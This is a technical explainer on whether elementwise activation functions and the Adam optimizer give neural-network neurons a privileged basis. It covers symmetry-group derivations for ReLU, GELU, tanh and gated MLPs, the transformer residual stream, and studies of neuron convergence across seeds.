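# Do activation functions and optimizers make individual neurons meaningful, and can convergence across training runs show it?

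## Neurons, coordinate axes and rotations

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces another. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. For example, one number might rise whenever a photograph contains fur, and another whenever the subject of a sentence is plural. If every number represented one recognisable property of the input, researchers could study the network one number at a time.

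Two parts of the usual design give some reason to think individual neurons might be meaningful. The activation function, a simple nonlinear function applied between layers, acts on each number separately. Adam, a widely used optimizer (the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training), rescales the adjustment to each weight using that weight's own history of gradients. Both treat individual numbers differently from mixtures of them. Some researchers also look for the same neurons in separately trained networks, reasoning that a neuron that keeps appearing is unlikely to be an accident. How strong either kind of evidence is depends on some elementary geometry.

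### Vectors, axes and changes of basis

The $n$ numbers that a layer produces for one input form its activation vector, which is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Each number is the point's coordinate along one axis. A basis is any set of $n$ independent directions that can be combined to make every vector in the space. The coordinate axes are one of infinitely many bases, and the same point has different coordinates in each, just as a house has different coordinates on a map whose grid runs north than on one whose grid follows the streets.

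In this report, a rotation is a change of basis by an orthogonal matrix $O$, one for which $O^\top O = I$. It preserves all lengths and angles and can be undone by applying $O^{-1}$. Reflections count as rotations too. A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so it only reorders the coordinates. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, as *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) points out, but most orthogonal matrices are not permutations, and a typical rotation replaces each coordinate with a mixture of all the coordinates. Permuting a layer's units changes only their numbering, which nobody treats as meaningful, but a typical rotation does not preserve the individual units.

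An elementwise nonlinearity is an activation function that applies the same function $\sigma$ to each coordinate separately. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, write it as $\sigma_n(x_1,\ldots,x_n) = (\sigma(x_1),\ldots,\sigma(x_n))$. The most common example is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one coordinate of the activation vector in a layer that applies such a function.

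Not every vector in a network consists of neurons. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position by itself. The MLP expands its input into a wide hidden layer, applies the nonlinearity there and projects the result back down. The coordinates of that hidden layer are neurons. The residual stream, which links the blocks, is a different kind of object. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as a running sum,

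$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)},$$

where $a^{(i)}$ and $m^{(i)}$ are the outputs of block $i$'s attention and MLP. Every block reads from this sum and adds to it, and no elementwise nonlinearity acts on it directly.

A seed is the number that determines a run's random initial weights and the order of its training data. Two runs that differ only in their seed have the same architecture, dataset and optimizer, but start from different weights.

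### What a rotation does to a network without nonlinearities

Take a network of two layers with no activation function, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use this case to show why a hidden coordinate can be empty of meaning. Insert a rotation after the first layer and its inverse before the second:

$$f(x) = W_2\, O^{-1}\, O\, W_1 x.$$

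The two insertions cancel, so the output is the same for every input. But the hidden vector changes from $W_1x$ to $OW_1x$, and in general all its coordinates change.

For example, suppose that $W_1x = (3, -1)$ for a certain input and that $W_2 = (1, 1)$, so the second layer adds the two coordinates and outputs 2. If $O$ rotates the plane by 45 degrees, the hidden vector becomes $(4/\sqrt2,\ 2/\sqrt2)$, or about $(2.83,\ 1.41)$, and the compensated second layer $W_2O^{-1}$ becomes $(0, \sqrt2)$. The output is still 2, and the two networks agree on every other input as well. Yet both hidden coordinates count equally in the original network, while the first coordinate has no influence on the output in the rotated one. An account of what the first coordinate "detects" would therefore describe an arbitrary choice of how to write the weights.

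Directions can still carry meaning in such a network, but the coordinate axes have no special status. If a direction in the hidden space tracks a property of the input, the rotated network has a corresponding direction that tracks it equally well.

If we now put a ReLU between the layers, $(3, -1)$ becomes $(3, 0)$ in the original network and the output is 3. In the rotated network both coordinates are positive, so the ReLU doesn't change them and the output is still 2. The rotation no longer cancels. Swapping the two coordinates still works, since $(-1, 3)$ becomes $(0, 3)$ and the sum is still 3. The full set of changes that still cancel with a given activation function in place is called that function's symmetry group, and it differs from one function to another.

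### Privileged bases and their limits

The usual term for this is a privileged basis, which comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). A basis is privileged when something about the architecture, such as an activation function, makes the basis directions special and so potentially encourages features to align with them. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, and it is axis-aligned when a single neuron, rather than a combination of many, represents it.

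By their definition, a privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes but, as they note, does not guarantee it. They consider such a basis the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable at all. Features can fail to line up mainly because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. The features cannot each have their own axis, so many neurons become polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features.

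Elhage and colleagues found that, in small networks with a fixed activation function, whether a neuron carried a single feature depended on how often features appeared in the data. They trained the networks to compress ten features into five hidden ReLU neurons and then reconstruct them. When each feature was present at least about half the time, every neuron carried a single feature. When each was present only 5 to 8 per cent of the time, eight features shared the five neurons, and no neuron carried only one. The neuron axes were equally privileged in both cases. For each setting, the researchers trained 1,000 networks and displayed the one with the lowest loss, so the results may not be typical. The ReLUs also serve no useful purpose in this task, but a second toy network, which needed them to compute absolute values, showed the same change with 100 features and 40 neurons.

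There is also evidence that the incentive can be effective. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small image autoencoders (networks that compress an image and reconstruct it) whose activation functions acted along chosen directions other than the coordinate axes. After training, the activation vectors clustered around the chosen directions and not around the axes. The activation function is the likely cause, because Bird kept the rest of the training as neutral between directions as possible, using plain momentum gradient descent and no normalisation or regularisation. However, the experiment showed a change in the overall distribution of activations, and Bird acknowledges that clustering over a whole dataset suggests but does not establish that particular neurons stand for particular concepts.

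The activation function is only one possible source of privilege. Bird also lists initialisation, normalisation, regularisation, the optimizer and the structure of the output layer. An L1 penalty, for example, is a form of regularisation that adds the absolute values of the hidden coordinates to the training loss. For the vectors above, the penalty is 4 before the rotation and about 4.24 after it, although the rotation doesn't change the vector's length. Training under such a penalty therefore favours some axes over others, even in a linear network.

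The optimizer matters most for the residual stream, where the cancellation argument predicts that no coordinate should stand out. But in large transformers, a few coordinates of the stream reach values up to twenty times as large as any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) provisionally attributed these large values to the Adam optimizer after a series of experiments. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, found no privileged basis in the residual stream of models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which, unlike Adam, does not rescale each weight's update separately. The term "privileged basis" therefore has to cover axes that the training process singles out as well as those that the architecture does.

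### Three claims that are easy to run together

The argument from activation functions and optimizers to meaningful neurons passes through claims that need different evidence:

- The design breaks rotational symmetry: there are rotations of a layer's coordinates that change what the network computes, or how it trains, even after the neighbouring weights compensate.
- Training places features on neurons: in the finished network, properties of the input line up with single axes.
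- Separate runs arrive at the same neurons, up to their order in the layer.

Algebra alone can establish that the design breaks the symmetry. Finding out where training has placed the features requires examining at least one trained network, and a claim about separate runs requires two or more. A convergent basis is a set of axes that independently trained networks share. Khosla and Williams contrast the "convergent basis hypothesis", that networks learn such a basis, with an "arbitrary basis hypothesis", that they learn representations of the same shape but with randomly rotated axes.

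A basis can be privileged without being convergent. Brown and colleagues took a trained image classifier, applied random rotations to its layers one after another, froze each rotated layer and retrained the layers above it. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as if the frozen layers had never been trained, so the axes mattered to that network. But when they compared networks trained from different seeds, the neurons were far from identical even under the best one-to-one matching, and making the networks wider hardly helped. Both results can hold because a ReLU fixes where the axes lie but not which features go on them, so two networks can assign features to the same number of neurons in different ways.

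Convergence can also come from sources other than the nonlinearity. Running the same deterministic training procedure twice with one seed produces identical hidden coordinates, even in a linear network, where they mean nothing. Brown and colleagues also trained a second network on top of the first few frozen blocks of another, and found that sharing only two blocks made the neurons in the two networks match significantly better. The second network had inherited part of its coordinate system from the first. The activation function cannot account for the improvement, because it was the same with and without the shared blocks.

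Khosla and Williams found that, even without frozen layers, networks from different seeds match better along their own axes than after a random rotation. They say the nonlinearity "might" explain this. The match alone can't support a stronger claim, because it shows that the two sets of axes agree but not what causes the agreement.

### Why the choice of unit matters

Explaining a network in terms of single neurons assumes that neurons are reasonable units, and much work relies on this assumption. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) surveys such work, including studies of neurons that detect particular word sequences, neurons that regulate a model's confidence, and families of neurons common to independently trained copies of the language model GPT-2. For some years, many researchers instead replaced neurons with learned units.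 A sparse autoencoder learns a larger set of directions, few of which are active at once, and a transcoder does something similar for the whole input-to-output computation of an MLP. Both require extra training and only approximate the original model.

Recent results have reopened the question of which units to study. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for subject-verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Sets drawn from the MLP's hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets drawn from the coordinates of the MLP's output, the vector that it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference. This is plausible, but the two vectors also differ in width, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the nonlinearity.

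Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reached a similar conclusion by examining the features that transcoders learn. Many of these features were close copies of single neurons, and in the later layers of the models they studied, such copies often accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. The copies were also the features that reappeared reliably when the researchers retrained the transcoder with another seed. The language model stayed the same, so this is evidence about the neurons of one network, not about whether two language models would share them. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over their full range they were clearly worse. For specific two-word phrases, the best-matching neuron almost never fired most strongly on the phrase itself, whereas the best transcoder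 feature did so for about three in four phrases.

Researchers use several tests to examine the three claims. Within one trained network, they compare neurons with random directions, or measure kurtosis (how heavy a distribution's tails are) before and after a rotation. They also rotate a layer and retrain the layers after it. Other tests train networks in rotated coordinates, or with rotation-equivariant optimizers, whose updates rotate with the coordinates. Researchers also measure how well neurons match across seeds, then repeat the measurement after randomly rotating one network's activations.

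## Which changes of basis an activation function allows

A linear network can absorb any rotation of its hidden layer, because the next weight matrix can undo it. When an activation function stands between the two matrices, the compensation has to pass through that function. Take a network that computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, and write $z = W_1x$ for the vector that enters the activation function. Suppose that two invertible matrices $A$ and $B$ satisfy

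$$\sigma(Az) = B\,\sigma(z)\quad\text{for every } z.$$

Then, as Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, show in one line,

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2B^{-1}B\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2B^{-1}\,\sigma(AW_1x).$$

The weights $AW_1$ and $W_2B^{-1}$ therefore compute the same function as $W_1$ and $W_2$, but with different hidden coordinates. To find a layer's symmetries, we look for every $A$ that has such a $B$. Godfrey and colleagues, in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such $A$ the intertwiner group of the activation function.

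The two matrices need not be equal, but $A$ determines $B$. If we set $z$ to each coordinate vector in turn (a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere), the condition becomes $\sigma(A) = B\,\sigma(I)$, where $\sigma$ acts on every entry of a matrix. So $B = \sigma(A)\,\sigma(I)^{-1}$, provided that $\sigma(I)$ is invertible, as it is for all the usual activation functions. We can test a candidate $A$ quickly by computing $B$ from this formula and trying a few vectors $z$, since a single failure rules $A$ out.

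### Why elementwise functions do not allow mixing

Godfrey and colleagues prove that every allowed $A$ is a permutation matrix multiplied by a diagonal matrix if $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, is neither constant nor a straight line, and is differentiable except at finitely many points. Such an $A$ can reorder the coordinates and rescale each one, but it can't mix them.

The proof takes only a few steps. Row $i$ of the condition is

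$$\sigma\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}z_k\Big) = \sum_k b_{ik}\,\sigma(z_k).$$

Differentiating with respect to $z_j$ gives

$$a_{ij}\,\sigma'\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}z_k\Big) = b_{ij}\,\sigma'(z_j).$$

The right-hand side depends on $z_j$ alone. If row $i$ of $A$ had two non-zero entries, $a_{ij}$ and $a_{ik}$, we could hold $z_j$ fixed and vary $z_k$. The argument of $\sigma'$ on the left would then range over all real numbers while the right-hand side stayed the same, so $\sigma'$ would be constant and $\sigma$ would be a straight line after all. So each row has exactly one non-zero entry, and because $A$ is invertible, these entries lie in different columns.

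Every permutation is allowed, since applying the same function to each coordinate and then reordering gives the same result as reordering first. The remaining question is which scale factors $\lambda$ have a $\mu$ such that $\sigma(\lambda t) = \mu\,\sigma(t)$ for all $t$.

- **No activation function.** The theorem doesn't apply, because $\sigma(t)=t$ is a straight line. Any invertible $A$ works, with $B = A$.
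- **ReLU.** If $\lambda$ is positive, $\max(0,\lambda t) = \lambda\max(0,t)$, so $\mu=\lambda$ works. If $\lambda$ is negative, setting $t=-1$ makes the left-hand side positive and the right-hand side zero. ReLU therefore allows permutations combined with positive scaling.
- **Tanh.** This S-shaped function levels off at 1 and −1. Letting $t$ go to infinity shows that $\mu$ must be 1 or −1, and comparing slopes at $t=0$ gives $\lambda=\mu$. Both signs work, because $\tanh(-t) = -\tanh(t)$, so tanh allows signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip the signs of some of them.
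- **GELU.** This smooth relative of ReLU is $t\,\Phi(t)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The condition requires $\Phi(\lambda t)/\Phi(t)$ to be constant. A negative $\lambda$ would make the numerator fall as the denominator rises. For a positive $\lambda$, letting $t$ go to infinity shows that the constant is 1, which forces $\lambda = 1$. Only permutations remain.

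The table adds some other functions for which Godfrey and colleagues worked out the allowed matrices. The last column keeps only the matrices that are also rotations, which rules out any scaling other than a change of sign.

| Activation function | Allowed $A$ | Matching $B$ | Allowed rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear layer) | any invertible matrix | $A$ | all |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | permutation with positive scaling | $A$ | permutations |
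| Tanh | permutation with sign flips | $A$ | signed permutations |
| GELU | permutation | $A$ | permutations |
| Sigmoid | permutation | $A$ | permutations |
| Power $t^d$, $d\ge2$ | permutation with any non-zero scaling | $A$ with each entry raised to the power $d$ | signed permutations |
| Gaussian bump $e^{-t^2/2}$ | permutation with sign flips | $A$ with all signs made positive | signed permutations |

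*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists tanh among the functions that allow only permutations, whereas *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) includes the sign flips, as the calculation above requires. Flipping the sign of a sigmoid neuron also leaves the network's function unchanged if the next layer can also adjust its bias, since $\text{sigmoid}(-t) = 1-\text{sigmoid}(t)$. The table omits this case because it covers only matrices.

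GELU lacks an exact scaling symmetry but comes close to having one. Away from zero it closely resembles ReLU, so a small rescaling causes little error. Godfrey and colleagues estimated the root-mean-square gap between $\text{GELU}(\lambda t)$ and $\lambda\,\text{GELU}(t)$ for inputs from a standard Gaussian, and found that for large $\lambda$ the gap grows by about 0.127 per unit of $\lambda$.

For ReLU, the symmetry group identifies the axes. Godfrey and colleagues show that its matrices map the positive half-axes onto one another, and that any other finite set of rays they preserve must also lie along the axes. A ray with two or more non-zero coordinates can't belong to such a set, because rescaling one of those coordinates can turn the ray in infinitely many directions. The paper suggests that this could justify the common practice of studying individual neurons. But the argument doesn't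 carry over to GELU. Its symmetries are permutations, which form a finite group, so every ray belongs to some finite set that they preserve. In two dimensions, for example, swapping the coordinates exchanges the directions $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$. The case for GELU's axes therefore has to rest on the fact that rotations in general aren't symmetries of GELU, rather than on which sets of rays the group preserves.

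### What happens when a rotation meets a ReLU

The failure is easy to see with two neurons. Take $z=(1,-1)$ and $z'=(1,-2)$. ReLU maps both to $(1,0)$. Now rotate the plane by 45 degrees first, with

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vectors become $(1.41,\,0)$ and $(2.12,\,-0.71)$, and ReLU turns these into $(1.41,\,0)$ and $(2.12,\,0)$. The rotated layer therefore gives different outputs for two inputs that the original layer maps to $(1,0)$. No later layer, even a nonlinear one, can recover the rotated outputs from the original one, because it would have to map $(1,0)$ to two different vectors.

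A later layer also can't recover the unrotated version's output from the rotated version's. The vector $(0,-2)$ rotates to $(1.41,\,-1.41)$, which ReLU maps to $(1.41,\,0)$, the same output that $(1,-1)$ gave. Without the rotation, ReLU maps $(0,-2)$ to $(0,0)$ and $(1,-1)$ to $(1,0)$. So each version of the layer discards information that the other keeps.

This is more than the general theorem proves, and it depends on ReLU sending all negative numbers to zero. Tanh and leaky ReLU (which multiplies negative numbers by a small positive slope) never map two different numbers to the same one, so a layer that uses them loses no information under either choice of axes. For these functions, the theorem shows that the next weight matrix can't undo a rotation, but several further layers might, at least approximately.

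Godfrey and colleagues checked the algebra on a small convolutional network that classifies photographs. They multiplied one layer's weights by either a random matrix from ReLU's group or a random rotation, froze the network through that layer, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell significantly less with matrices from ReLU's group, as expected, because the next layer can cancel those exactly.

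### Activation functions without special axes

Nonlinearity alone does not make the axes special. A radial activation function multiplies the whole vector by a number that depends only on its length:

$$\sigma(z) = f(\lVert z\rVert)\,z.$$

A rotation $O$ doesn't change lengths, so

$$\sigma(Oz) = f(\lVert Oz\rVert)\,Oz = O\,f(\lVert z\rVert)\,z = O\,\sigma(z).$$

The function is rotation-equivariant, meaning that its output rotates in the same way as its input. Every rotation is therefore allowed, with $B=A$. For example, let $f$ shorten each vector by one unit, or map it to zero if its length is less than one. Then $f$ shrinks $(1,-1)$, which has length 1.41, to about $(0.29,\,-0.29)$. Rotating $(1,-1)$ by 45° first gives $(1.41,\,0)$, which $f$ shrinks to $(0.41,\,0)$. Rotating $(0.29,\,-0.29)$ by 45° gives the same result.

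A radial function changes a vector's length but not its direction, and each output coordinate depends on every input coordinate. *Universal approximation and model compression for radial neural networks* (2021) applies such functions to an entire hidden layer and uses the resulting rotational symmetry to compress the network. Radial networks are a useful control because they are nonlinear but their activation functions give no coordinate a special role, and researchers have trained them to test the argument about neurons.

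An activation function can also privilege axes other than the coordinate axes. If we rotate a vector by $O$, apply ReLU, and rotate back, the allowed changes of basis are those of ReLU expressed in the rotated coordinates. Bird could therefore use activation functions to draw activations towards directions he chose.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer contains several kinds of vector, and the same procedure gives different answers for them.

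**MLP hidden layer.** The activation function here is elementwise, so GELU allows only permutations, and ReLU also allows positive scaling. Engineers have a practical reason to want rotations too. Rotating the activations can spread out unusually large values, which helps with quantisation (storing a network's numbers in fewer bits). *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that one can insert a rotation after the nonlinearity and cancel it in the down-projection (the matrix that maps the hidden layer back to the residual stream), but that the weights cannot fully absorb it. The rotation cannot be moved back through the nonlinearity into the earlier matrix, so the network would need to perform an extra rotation whenever it runs.

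**Gated MLP.** Many language models use a version with two branches, whose hidden vector is

$$h = \phi(g)\odot v,\qquad g = W_{\text{gate}}\,x,\quad v = W_{\text{up}}\,x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The function $\phi$ is often GELU or SiLU, which is $t\cdot\text{sigmoid}(t)$. The argument for GELU applies to SiLU almost unchanged, so the gate branch allows only permutations.

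The value branch $v$ has no activation function of its own, but we can't rotate it freely because it is multiplied by the gate. If the gate is $\phi(g) = (1,0)$, the value vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(1,-2)$ both produce $(1,0)$. After a 45-degree rotation of the value branch, they produce $(1.41,\,0)$ and $(2.12,\,0)$, as in the ReLU example. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, point out that we can multiply each value coordinate by any non-zero number and divide it out again in the down-projection. We can't do this with gate coordinates. Since the number may be negative, the sign of a gated neuron's activation is only a convention. Any reordering has to apply to both branches.

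The product would single out the axes even if $\phi$ were the identity. Multiplying coordinate by coordinate produces only terms of the form $g_jv_j$, and mixing the coordinates of either branch would introduce cross terms $g_jv_k$ with $j\neq k$. Someone who looked only for activation functions would therefore miss this source of privilege.

**Queries and keys.** An attention head compares two positions in the text by taking the dot product of a query vector $q$ from one and a key vector $k$ from the other. If we replace $q$ by $Mq$ and $k$ by $(M^{-1})^\top k$, the dot product doesn't change. The softmax that follows acts on the dot products, not on the coordinates of $q$ and $k$, so any invertible matrix $M$ is allowed.

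Rotary position embedding (RoPE), a common way to encode word positions, reduces this freedom. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and turns each pair by an angle that depends on the position. Any rotation of the queries and keys must now commute with all these turns, and *GaugeQuant* shows that this leaves only an independent rotation within each pair. A researcher could therefore reasonably ask what one pair does, but the individual axes within its plane remain arbitrary.

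**Values.** Attention adds up value vectors from different positions, weighted by the softmax, and then applies an output matrix. The sum is linear in the value vectors, so the output matrix can undo any invertible change of basis applied to them. Each head can have its own change of basis. We can reorder whole heads but not mix them, because each has its own attention weights. In grouped-query attention, where several heads share one set of values, *GaugeQuant* adds that those heads must also share a rotation.

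**Residual stream.** The blocks read from the residual stream through a normalisation step. The simplest version is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root-mean-square of its coordinates:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(r) = \sqrt d\;\frac{r}{\lVert r\rVert},$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. This is a radial function, with $f(\lVert r\rVert) = \sqrt d/\lVert r\rVert$, and so it commutes with every rotation. *ARO* (2026) derives the consequence for the whole network. If we rotate the stream by $G$, every matrix that writes to the stream has to rotate its output by $G$, and every matrix that reads from it has to undo the rotation. The network then computes the same function. All layers need the same $G$, because each adds its output to a sum that it shares with the others.

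These results agree with Elhage and colleagues, who classify transformer MLPs as having a privileged basis and the residual stream as lacking one. However, the residual stream's classification depends on how we treat a few smaller components.

### Other operations that depend on the axes

In practice, RMSNorm usually ends by multiplying each coordinate $i$ by a learned gain $\gamma_i$. Multiplying coordinates by different numbers does not commute with a rotation that mixes them. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, therefore finds that the residual stream allows only signed permutations, as long as no two coordinates have equal gains in every layer. He examined the stored gains of five public models and found no such pair. Li and Shen nevertheless allow every rotation, because they first move the gains into the next weight matrix:

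$$W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,\text{RMSNorm}(r) = \big(W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\text{RMSNorm}(r).$$

These claims are consistent, because Sweeney asks which changes of basis keep the gains as separate per-coordinate parameters, and he notes that full rotational freedom returns once the weights absorb the gains. The gains do not privilege any axis in the function that a finished network computes. That conclusion doesn't extend to training, because the optimizer updates each coordinate's gain separately.

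LayerNorm, the older form of normalisation, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, and this step depends on the basis too. It turns $(3,1)$ into $(1,-1)$, which a 45-degree rotation would take to $(1.41,\,0)$. If we rotate first and then subtract the mean, we get $(-0.71,\,0.71)$. But subtracting the mean only removes the component along $(1,1,\ldots,1)$, which makes the same angle with every axis. Any rotation that leaves this direction in place commutes with the subtraction, so the subtraction gives features no reason to settle on a particular coordinate. Theus and colleagues, like Li and Shen, move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

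Sweeney finds that when LayerNorm's gains are left in place, the stream allows only permutations and a simultaneous flip of all signs. In his numerical tests, random relabellings that the rules allow changed the outputs of seven models by at most about 0.0001, which is rounding error. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, produced an error of more than 100.

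Besides Adam, several other operations treat coordinates separately:

- Dropout sets randomly chosen coordinates to zero during training. It discards whole coordinates of the current basis, and in a rotated basis it would discard different directions. It has no effect once training is over.
- Batch normalisation, common in image networks, divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation over a batch of examples. During training this distinguishes the axes even without an activation function. Afterwards the divisors are constants, which the neighbouring weights can absorb.
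- Low-precision arithmetic rounds each coordinate on its own, so two networks that are identical on paper can differ slightly in practice.

Weight decay, by contrast, favours no axis, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, and rotating a weight matrix leaves that sum unchanged. Rescaling does change the sum, so two ReLU networks that differ only in the scale of their neurons compute the same function but train differently under weight decay. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out such effects.

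### What the derivation leaves open

The derivation covers linear changes of basis that work for every input and every setting of the weights. Particular networks can allow other changes that leave their outputs the same. For example, Zhao and colleagues describe a ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of zero. It outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, although no permutation or positive scaling turns one setting into the other. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, permutations and sign flips are the only ways to change a tanh network's weights without changing the function it computes. For ReLU networks, they have proved comparable results only in special cases.

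This additional freedom can include rotations. If a layer's biases are so large that no neuron falls below zero on any input in the data, the ReLU has no effect. The neighbouring weights, with suitable new biases, can then absorb any rotation, just as in a linear network. Whether a ReLU distinguishes the axes in practice therefore depends on how often its neurons cross zero, which we can only find out by running the trained network on data.

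The allowed matrices depend on $\sigma$, not on what the network has learned. An MLP with random weights has the same special axes as a trained one, although its neurons need not represent anything recognisable. This algebra therefore cannot show that features lie on the axes.

The derivation also doesn't determine which neuron represents which feature. A layer of $n$ neurons has $n!$ orderings, and they are all equivalent under an ordinary activation function. Lim and colleagues built an activation function called FiGLU that distinguishes between them. It is defined as $\sigma(z) = \text{sigmoid}(Fz)\odot z$, where $F$ is a random matrix that stays fixed during training. Each neuron's gate depends on its own fixed weighted sum of all the coordinates, so swapping two neurons changes the function.

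They then trained pairs of networks separately, with the same $F$ in both, and averaged the weights of each pair. Averaging standard networks usually works poorly, partly because neurons in the same position compute different functions. Averaged FiGLU networks did better, but not as well as standard networks whose neurons the researchers had matched before averaging. Even an architecture that gives every neuron its own identity therefore only partly improved the agreement between runs, and ReLU, tanh and GELU give neurons no such identity.

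## How Adam makes training depend on the coordinate axes

A network that works equally well in every basis may still train differently in each. Suppose two copies of a network differ only by a rotation of a hidden layer, and the neighbouring weights absorb that rotation, as they can in a linear network. The copies compute the same function before training. They continue to do so after every update if the optimizer is rotation-equivariant, but with Adam they usually compute different functions after the first update.

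### Adam's update rule

Let $g_t$ be the gradient at step $t$, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight. Gradient descent subtracts $\eta g_t$ from the weights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the square of its gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t,\qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot g_t.$$

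Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small in the early steps. Adam corrects this by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, giving $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. The weights $\theta$ then change by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$, often $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero. The square root and the division act on each coordinate separately, so a weight whose gradients are consistently small moves about as far as one whose gradients are consistently large.

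The first average causes no trouble, because rotating an average of gradients gives the same result as averaging the rotated gradients. The second average does, because squaring each coordinate does not commute with rotation. Consider the gradient $(3,4)$ and the rotation

$$R = \frac15\begin{pmatrix}3&4\\-4&3\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns it into $(5,0)$. Squaring first gives $(9,16)$, which $R$ turns into $(18.2,\,2.4)$. Rotating first and then squaring gives $(25,0)$.

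On the first step, the bias corrections make $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1\odot g_1$, so each weight moves by $-\eta\,g/(|g|+\varepsilon)$. When $|g|$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$, this is almost exactly $-\eta$ times the sign of $g$. If the gradient is $(3,4)$, gradient descent moves along $-(0.6,\,0.8)$, while Adam moves along about $-(1,1)$, which is about 8 degrees away. In the rotated axes, the gradient is $(5,0)$ and Adam moves along $-(1,0)$. In the original axes, that is $-(0.6,\,0.8)$, the same direction as gradient descent. The loss and the starting point are the same in both cases, so Adam's step differs only because the weights are written in different coordinates.

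Adam's updates depend on the axes but don't necessarily move weights along them. The direction $(1,1)$ is as far from both axes as a direction in the plane can be, so the update rule alone doesn't imply that features will end up on the axes.

### Why Adam cannot choose which neuron takes which feature

Some rotations commute with Adam. For example, swapping the two coordinates of the gradient $(3,4)$ and flipping the sign of the new first one gives $(-4,3)$. The squares are reordered to $(16,9)$, and Adam's first step is along $(-1,1)$, which is the same rotation applied to $(1,1)$, the step direction for the original gradient. As Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Adam is equivariant under all signed permutations, since squaring removes the signs and reordering commutes with any elementwise operation.

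If we reorder a layer's neurons in the initial weights, Adam therefore produces the same training run with the neurons in the new order. Standard random initialisation makes every ordering equally likely at the start, so every ordering is equally likely at the end. Adam can favour the neuron axes as a group, but neither Adam nor an ordinary activation function assigns a particular feature to a particular neuron.

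### Which optimizers are rotation-equivariant

Singh studies losses that depend on two matrices only through their product, $L(U,V) = f(UV^\top)$. The two-layer linear network from the first section has this form, with $U$ as its second layer and $V^\top$ as its first. Replacing $(U,V)$ by $(UQ,VQ)$, where $Q$ is a rotation, leaves the product unchanged. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $U$ is $G = FV$, where $F$ is the gradient with respect to the product. After the rotation it is $FVQ = GQ$, so the gradient rotates with the weights. The optimizer has to do the same. If $\Phi(G)$ is its update, the requirement is

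$$\Phi(GQ) = \Phi(G)\,Q\quad\text{for every rotation } Q.$$

Adapting an earlier theorem about equivariant functions, Singh shows that an optimizer that uses only the current gradient meets this requirement exactly when its update has the form

$$\Phi(G) = H(GG^\top)\,G,$$

where $H$ can be any matrix-valued function. Every such update is equivariant because $(GQ)(GQ)^\top = GG^\top$. The converse holds because two gradients with the same $GG^\top$ differ only by a rotation, so an equivariant optimizer has to apply the same $H$ to both.

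An optimizer that applies a fixed nonlinear function $\phi$ to each entry of the gradient is never equivariant under rotation. Rotating a row of zeros changes nothing, so equivariance requires $\phi(0)=0$. Rotating the row $(x,0)$ by an angle $\alpha$ then requires $\phi(x\cos\alpha) = \phi(x)\cos\alpha$ for every angle, which only a linear function satisfies. Elementwise nonlinear activation functions rule out mixing the coordinates for much the same reason.

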